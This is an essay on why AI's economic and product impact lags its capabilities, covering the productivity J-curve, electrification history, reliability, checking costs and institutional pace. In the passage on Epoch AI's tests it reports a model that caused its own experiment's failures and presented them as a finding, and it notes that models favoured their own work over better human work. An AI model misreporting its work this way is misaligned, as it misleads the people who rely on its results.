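In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s, even as companies filled their offices with computers. From about 1995 to 2004, it grew nearly twice as fast, and economists credited much of the improvement to computers and the industries that made them. People who expect a great deal from AI often cite this delay and the slow spread of electric motors.

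Productivity is growing quite well today, so the comparison is not exact. The puzzle this time is that the growth began too early for AI to have caused it.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers one explanation for such delays. To benefit from a new technology, firms first have to redesign jobs, train staff and clean up their data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If a company moves 5 of its 100 workers from serving customers to redesigning its processes, its measured output per worker falls by about 5%, although everyone is as busy as before. Later the new processes raise output, and measured productivity rises by more than the real gain, because the statistics also miss the capital that the earlier work created. On a graph, the dip and later climb look like a J.

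The size of the error in any year is roughly

measured growth − true growth = *k* × *g*ₖ − *i* × *g*ᵢ

Here *i* is the hidden investment as a share of output, *k* is the share of output that the hidden capital produces, and *g*ᵢ and *g*ₖ are the growth rates of the investment and the capital. Suppose that early on, hidden investment is 1% of output and growing by 50% a year, while the capital produces 0.2% of output and is growing by 60% a year. Measured growth is too low by 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 percentage points. If, ten years later, investment has levelled off while the capital produces 3% of output and is still growing by 8% a year, measured growth is too high by 0.24 percentage points.

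For computers and software, the researchers estimated that true productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. An error of that size could easily hide the early effects of AI. The manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied show the same pattern, with losses at first and later gains for the earliest adopters.

The theory's weakness is that nearly any disappointing figure fits it. Flat profits at the 493 companies could mean that they are investing in reorganisation, or that AI isn't much use to them. But the two explanations predict different results later. If the J-curve is right, firms that have reorganised their work around AI should pull ahead of similar firms that haven't, and the earliest should do so first. In the manufacturing study, the gains appeared among firms that had used AI for four years or more. If companies that reorganised around AI in 2025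 are no more productive than similar firms by 2030, and have stopped spending heavily on the changeover, the J-curve theory will have been wrong about AI.

Evidence that firms had spent little on reorganising would also count against the theory, because there would then be no hidden investment to explain weak results. Researchers could check this now by asking companies how many staff hours go into retraining and redesign. The McKinsey survey gives a small early sign that the theory may be wrong. Among organisations that use AI, the share using it beyond experiments and pilots rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share of respondents reporting a large effect on profit stayed at about 6%. The theory allows for a delay of well over a year, but the same result in 2029 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

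## Why would useful products lag behind the models?

The J-curve describes companies that already have AI products and are still reorganising around them. New kinds of product may also be slow to appear. People who think so disagree about whether the main obstacle is a shortage of time, unreliable models, slow work elsewhere or uninterested users.

### Factories and the electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed how slowly factories adopted electricity after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't supply half until about 1920.

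A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so every machine had to stand near it. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest.

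Few owners would tear down a working mill to do this, so the change mostly came later, with new buildings and cheaper electricity. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points, and David linked roughly half of the increase to the spread of electric motors.

Adding an AI button to an email program is a bit like putting the big motor on the old shaft. If products lag mainly because work has to be redesigned, new companies that plan their work around AI should produce new kinds of product before established companies do, even when both rent the same models. ChatGPT and Claude Code came from young companies, but those companies also make the models, so firms that only rent them would be a better test.

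### How long earlier killer apps took

| Technology | First available | Killer app | Launched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1975 (Altair 8800) or 1977 (Apple II) | VisiCalc | 1979 | 2 to 4 years |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | Amazon | 1995 | 4 years |
| iPhone | 2007 | WhatsApp, Uber, Instagram | 2009 to 2010 | 2 to 3 years |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | None agreed | | 4 years so far |

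By this measure, AI is no longer especially early. The case for patience is stronger if we count from a product's launch to its wide use. Amazon sold only about $500,000 worth of books in 1995. O'Reilly recalls thinking of Amazon as the VisiCalc of 2005, after a friend bought a first computer to shop there. In mid-2011, four years after the iPhone launched, Uber operated in only a few American cities. If AI follows the same pattern, its killer app may already exist as a small, little-known product.

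Coding agents also became useful only in 2025, so products that depend on them have had less than two years to appear. But if we restart the count with each better model, the claim that products are merely lagging can never be proved wrong. It would be fairer to count from early 2025. On the iPhone's timetable, the best-known products built on agents would then launch by about 2028.

A sceptic can object that failed technologies also had long periods of little use. AT&T opened public booths for video calls in three American cities in 1964 and began to offer its Picturephone to offices in 1970, but hardly anyone wanted one. In 1975, a defender of the Picturephone could have cited the slow adoption of the electric motor and argued that the Picturephone just needed another 20 years.

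The objection is right that a lag is not evidence of later success. Suppose 80% of the technologies that eventually transform something still have no killer app after four years, compared with 100% of those that never do. Someone who began with even odds should then lower the chance of success from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44%. Four years without a killer app is therefore only weak evidence against a technology. The history of electric motors is useful mainly for showing that such a lag doesn't prove failure.

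Other facts distinguish AI from the Picturephone much better. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, and more than a billion people choose to use an assistant each week. AI clearly won't disappear for lack of users, but it is less certain that anything as important as the assistant and the coding agent will follow.

### Is the assistant a browser?

O'Reilly thinks the most important products come from people who build on a new technology, and rarely from its first showpiece. In 1993 O'Reilly's company demonstrated GNN, an early commercial website, at a trade show. Visitors could hardly believe that clicking a link brought up a picture from a computer thousands of miles away. They didn't understand the difference between the browser and the pages it displayed, and most people thought the browser was the killer app.

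By 1995 the web's future looked like a fight between Netscape and Microsoft over who would own it. Microsoft won, but most of the value went to companies such as Amazon and Google, which had worked out what the web made possible. In November 2026 O'Reilly argued that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the browsers of this era, and that the contest between their makers may matter less than it seems.

O'Reilly calls coding agents "plumbing" and compares them to BASIC, the simple programming language in which Bricklin wrote the first VisiCalc. BASIC let many people write programs, but the killer app was a single program, VisiCalc. If vibe coding is similar, a flood of little-used apps isn't evidence for or against it. One good app could make up for all the others, and the little-used apps would look the same whether or not someone was about to write it.

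The comparison between assistants and browsers has a weak point, because a browser depends on websites to be useful, while an assistant can translate a letter or explain homework itself. The search engine may be a closer parallel. In 1998 it also looked like a way to reach other products, and billions of people now use it every day. O'Reilly allows for this possibility and names ChatGPT, Claude Code and personal agents such as Muse and Dots as possible killer apps.

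The browser comparison works better for profits. Websites ran in any browser, so Netscape's users could easily switch, and people seem to switch between AI assistants almost as easily. The assistant could therefore be the lasting product even if no single company earns much from it.

Data on how people spend their time with AI could settle the question. If assistants are like browsers, people should spend a growing share of that time on products that other companies have built on the models, as web users did with Amazon and Facebook. Moore's ranking has so few newcomers that it supports the case for the assistant for now, although a ranking of internet software in 1995 would have supported the same case for Netscape's browser.

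### Nearly good enough

Models may also be less useful than their test scores suggest, which would leave less of a lag to explain. Suppose an agent needs to get 20 steps right to book a holiday and can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it books the right holiday 82% of the time. At 95% a step, that falls to 36%. Either agent would look impressive in a demonstration, but few people would trust it to make purchases for them.

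In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI then marked the work against the requirements it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. That figure may overstate how much of the job they had done, because they may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the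 runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. This gap suggests that benchmarks miss much of what matters in office work. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to let them check themselves.

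These results may understate how useful the models are. Epoch AI has professional designers, and Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where a designer made a clean one. A small charity with no designer might be happy with the cluttered chart. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes the models look less useful than they are.

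AI agents' scores on freelance work are also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that an agent using Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. The increase took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

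Better models probably account for only some of that rise. The newer agents could also operate graphical programs directly, and they could revise each piece of work after a second agent criticised it as a demanding client would. A company can therefore make a product more reliable without waiting for the next model.

If reliability is the main obstacle, useful products should come in bursts, each soon after models become good enough at a particular job, and people should adopt them without years of reorganisation. Epoch AI's chart task fits that prediction, as does the jump in output among Claude Code users after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Under the electric-motor account, the rise should be slower and smoother.

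### Who checks the work?

Reliability matters partly because checking takes time. If *p* is the chance that a model's work is acceptable, *c* the time it takes to check and *r* the time it takes to redo, then

expected time = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose a person needs four hours to write a report, one hour to check a model's version and four hours to redo it if it's wrong. With a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the expected time is 60 + 0.1 × 240 = 84 minutes. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would lower it to about 62 minutes. Keeping the old model but cutting the check to 20 minutes would lower it to 44 minutes. Once a model is fairly good, better tools for checking can save more time than a better model.

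The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz argues in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* (2026) that AI companies have neglected such tools. Chat assistants carry a warning in small grey print that they make mistakes. ChatGPT's label tells people to check important information, and Lefkowitz wonders how they are supposed to know which information is important. The companies leave the checking to their customers, who can save time by skipping it.

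Lefkowitz would turn the answer into a worksheet, with a box to tick beside every claim and space to note how the user checked it. A research tool would show each source's exact words in large type, with the AI's summary in small type underneath. An ordinary program would copy the quotations so that the model couldn't garble them. For coding, Lefkowitz wants developers to check an agent's work before they pass it on, because many leave that to the colleague who reviews the code.

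Assistants often link to their sources, and coding agents run tests and show what they have changed, so the complaint that users get no tools for checking output goes too far. Tick boxes wouldn't force anyone to read carefully, and a person who wants a soup recipe doesn't need a worksheet. But the complaint is fair for professional work, where the harm from one invented citation can outweigh what the tool saves.

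Scientists already seem to check more when the work is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise. These figures exclude any checking they did outside ChatGPT, so the total amount of checking is probably higher.

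If Lefkowitz is right, a legal or medical product with excellent checking tools should win customers from rivals that run on the same model, or even a better one. If customers consistently choose the product with the better model instead, something other than poor checking tools is holding AI products back.

### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

Even if a model were perfectly reliable, people and physical processes would still delay products. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total by only a fifth. The weak-link estimates for software describe the same problem, with code accumulating faster than people can review it.

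The most direct evidence comes from scientific research. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, including some at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

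If a laboratory has the staff to run ten experiments a month, and AI raises the number its researchers think of from ten to 15, the backlog grows by five each month and the number of results stays the same. The laboratory may still benefit, because it can now choose the best ten ideas from 15. Discoveries therefore won't increase in proportion to ideas, but a growing backlog doesn't mean that AI has failed.

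Much of the remaining work is physical, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. Interviewed by Gamble (2026) for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not be good at yet. Some of the rest is checking AI's output, which takes up part of the time scientists save by using it, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

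The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and many probably had a growing list of untested ideas long before ChatGPT. Productive scientists may also be quicker both to adopt AI and to think of new experiments. The net difference of 16 percentage points suggests a shift but doesn't show that AI caused it. Google has a commercial interest because it sells AI to scientists, although a finding that its customers can't keep up with their ideas does little to promote its products.

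To find out whether the constraint is physical testing or unreliable answers, researchers could compare laboratories that get the same new model. If it is physical testing, a better model should help most where robots can run hundreds of experiments overnight, and do little where people run each one by hand. If it is unreliable answers, both kinds of laboratory should benefit.

### Attention, copying and money

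A good product can also go unused. People have limited free time, and a new app usually has to displace something they already like. This may be why downloads hardly changed when the number of new iPhone apps doubled.

Better models may not give them a reason to look. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Fable 5.2 is excellent for difficult or very long tasks but not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". This is one experienced user's judgment about two recent models from the same company. Still, if an older assistant already plans a week of meals well, progress in physics or programming won't improve those plans.

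Large companies have an advantage in distribution. When a start-up shows that an AI feature is popular, an established firm can copy it and offer it to hundreds of millions of people. Established firms also have reasons to add AI to what they already sell. Battelle argues that because AI answers are expensive to produce, each company puts them where it expects the best return. For Google that means search and office software, for Microsoft business applications, and for Amazon shopping. As a result, these firms add AI features to existing products more than they release unexpected new ones.

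AI labs that make assistants are another threat to small companies. People mostly want general things from a chatbot, such as answers and advice, so Goedecke, a software engineer, expects them to use ChatGPT rather than a separate chatbot. The labs also get their own new models first and can train a model while building the product around it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Someone with an idea for a consumer AI product may therefore reasonably decide not to build it.

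Moore thinks the AI industry's reliance on subscriptions and usage charges, instead of advertising, has probably also limited deeper adoption. Suppose an assistant has 1,100 users and 100 of them pay $20 a month, which is close to the actual share of users who pay. Its revenue is $2,000 a month, or about $1.80 per user, and that has to cover subscribers' heavy use as well as everyone else's. If advertisers paid $1 a month for each of the 1,000 free users, revenue would rise by half, and the company could afford to give those users a better model.

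That explanation is plausible but mostly untested. Free users may ask little of an assistant because the free version is limited, or because they have little to ask. The spread of advertising and free personal agents should help show which is true. If money was the obstacle, people who get a better free product should start using it for new things, even though the underlying model has been available to subscribers for months. If they keep asking the same few questions, they lacked a reason to use AI more, and changing how companies charge for it won't increase their use.

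### Slow institutions or unused abilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss several of these obstacles together in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, getting people to adopt the products, and changing organisations and laws to suit. AI methods can improve very quickly without speeding up the later stages, because those depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

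They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. Even if an AI scores well on a medical exam, a hospital needs trials, new procedures and an agreement about who is responsible when something goes wrong before it can let the AI choose treatments. Safety rules and caution delay even a product that works.

They argue that ChatGPT's rapid growth is weaker evidence against their view than it looks, because the number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of how much people use it. Surveys of American workers support this argument, since far more employees use AI occasionally than every day. Individuals can start using an assistant in a minute, but a company or a court takes much longer to change how it works.

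AI companies see the same gap but are more hopeful about it. OpenAI calls it a "capability overhang", meaning that models can already do much more than most people ask of them. If so, better products and better training for users could bring large gains quickly, without further progress in the models.

AI's uneven benefits give this view some support. In the survey of American workers by Lazer and colleagues, 8% of workers accounted for half of the hours saved, although nearly anyone can buy the tools they used. If the other workers learned to use AI equally well, the total could be far larger. But some of that 8% are programmers whose work suits AI, and a nurse who copied their habits wouldn't save as much time. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, success also depended on knowing the subject, which a short course in using AI can't teach.

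The labs have an interest in the overhang view, because it puts the fault with users rather than the product. Epoch AI's tests also suggest that the overhang is smaller than benchmarks imply, since a model that fails every task in an office has less ability to leave unused.

A company could test these views against each other by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams a month of training in AI without changing its procedures. If the labs are right, the trained teams should soon produce much more. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the training should make little difference until the company also changes who approves the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

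To find out what limits new uses, a company could also keep some teams on today's models for three years while others move to each new release. If both groups kept finding valuable new uses at about the same rate, the limit would be people and institutions. If the teams with old models ran out of new uses within months, the limit would be the models.
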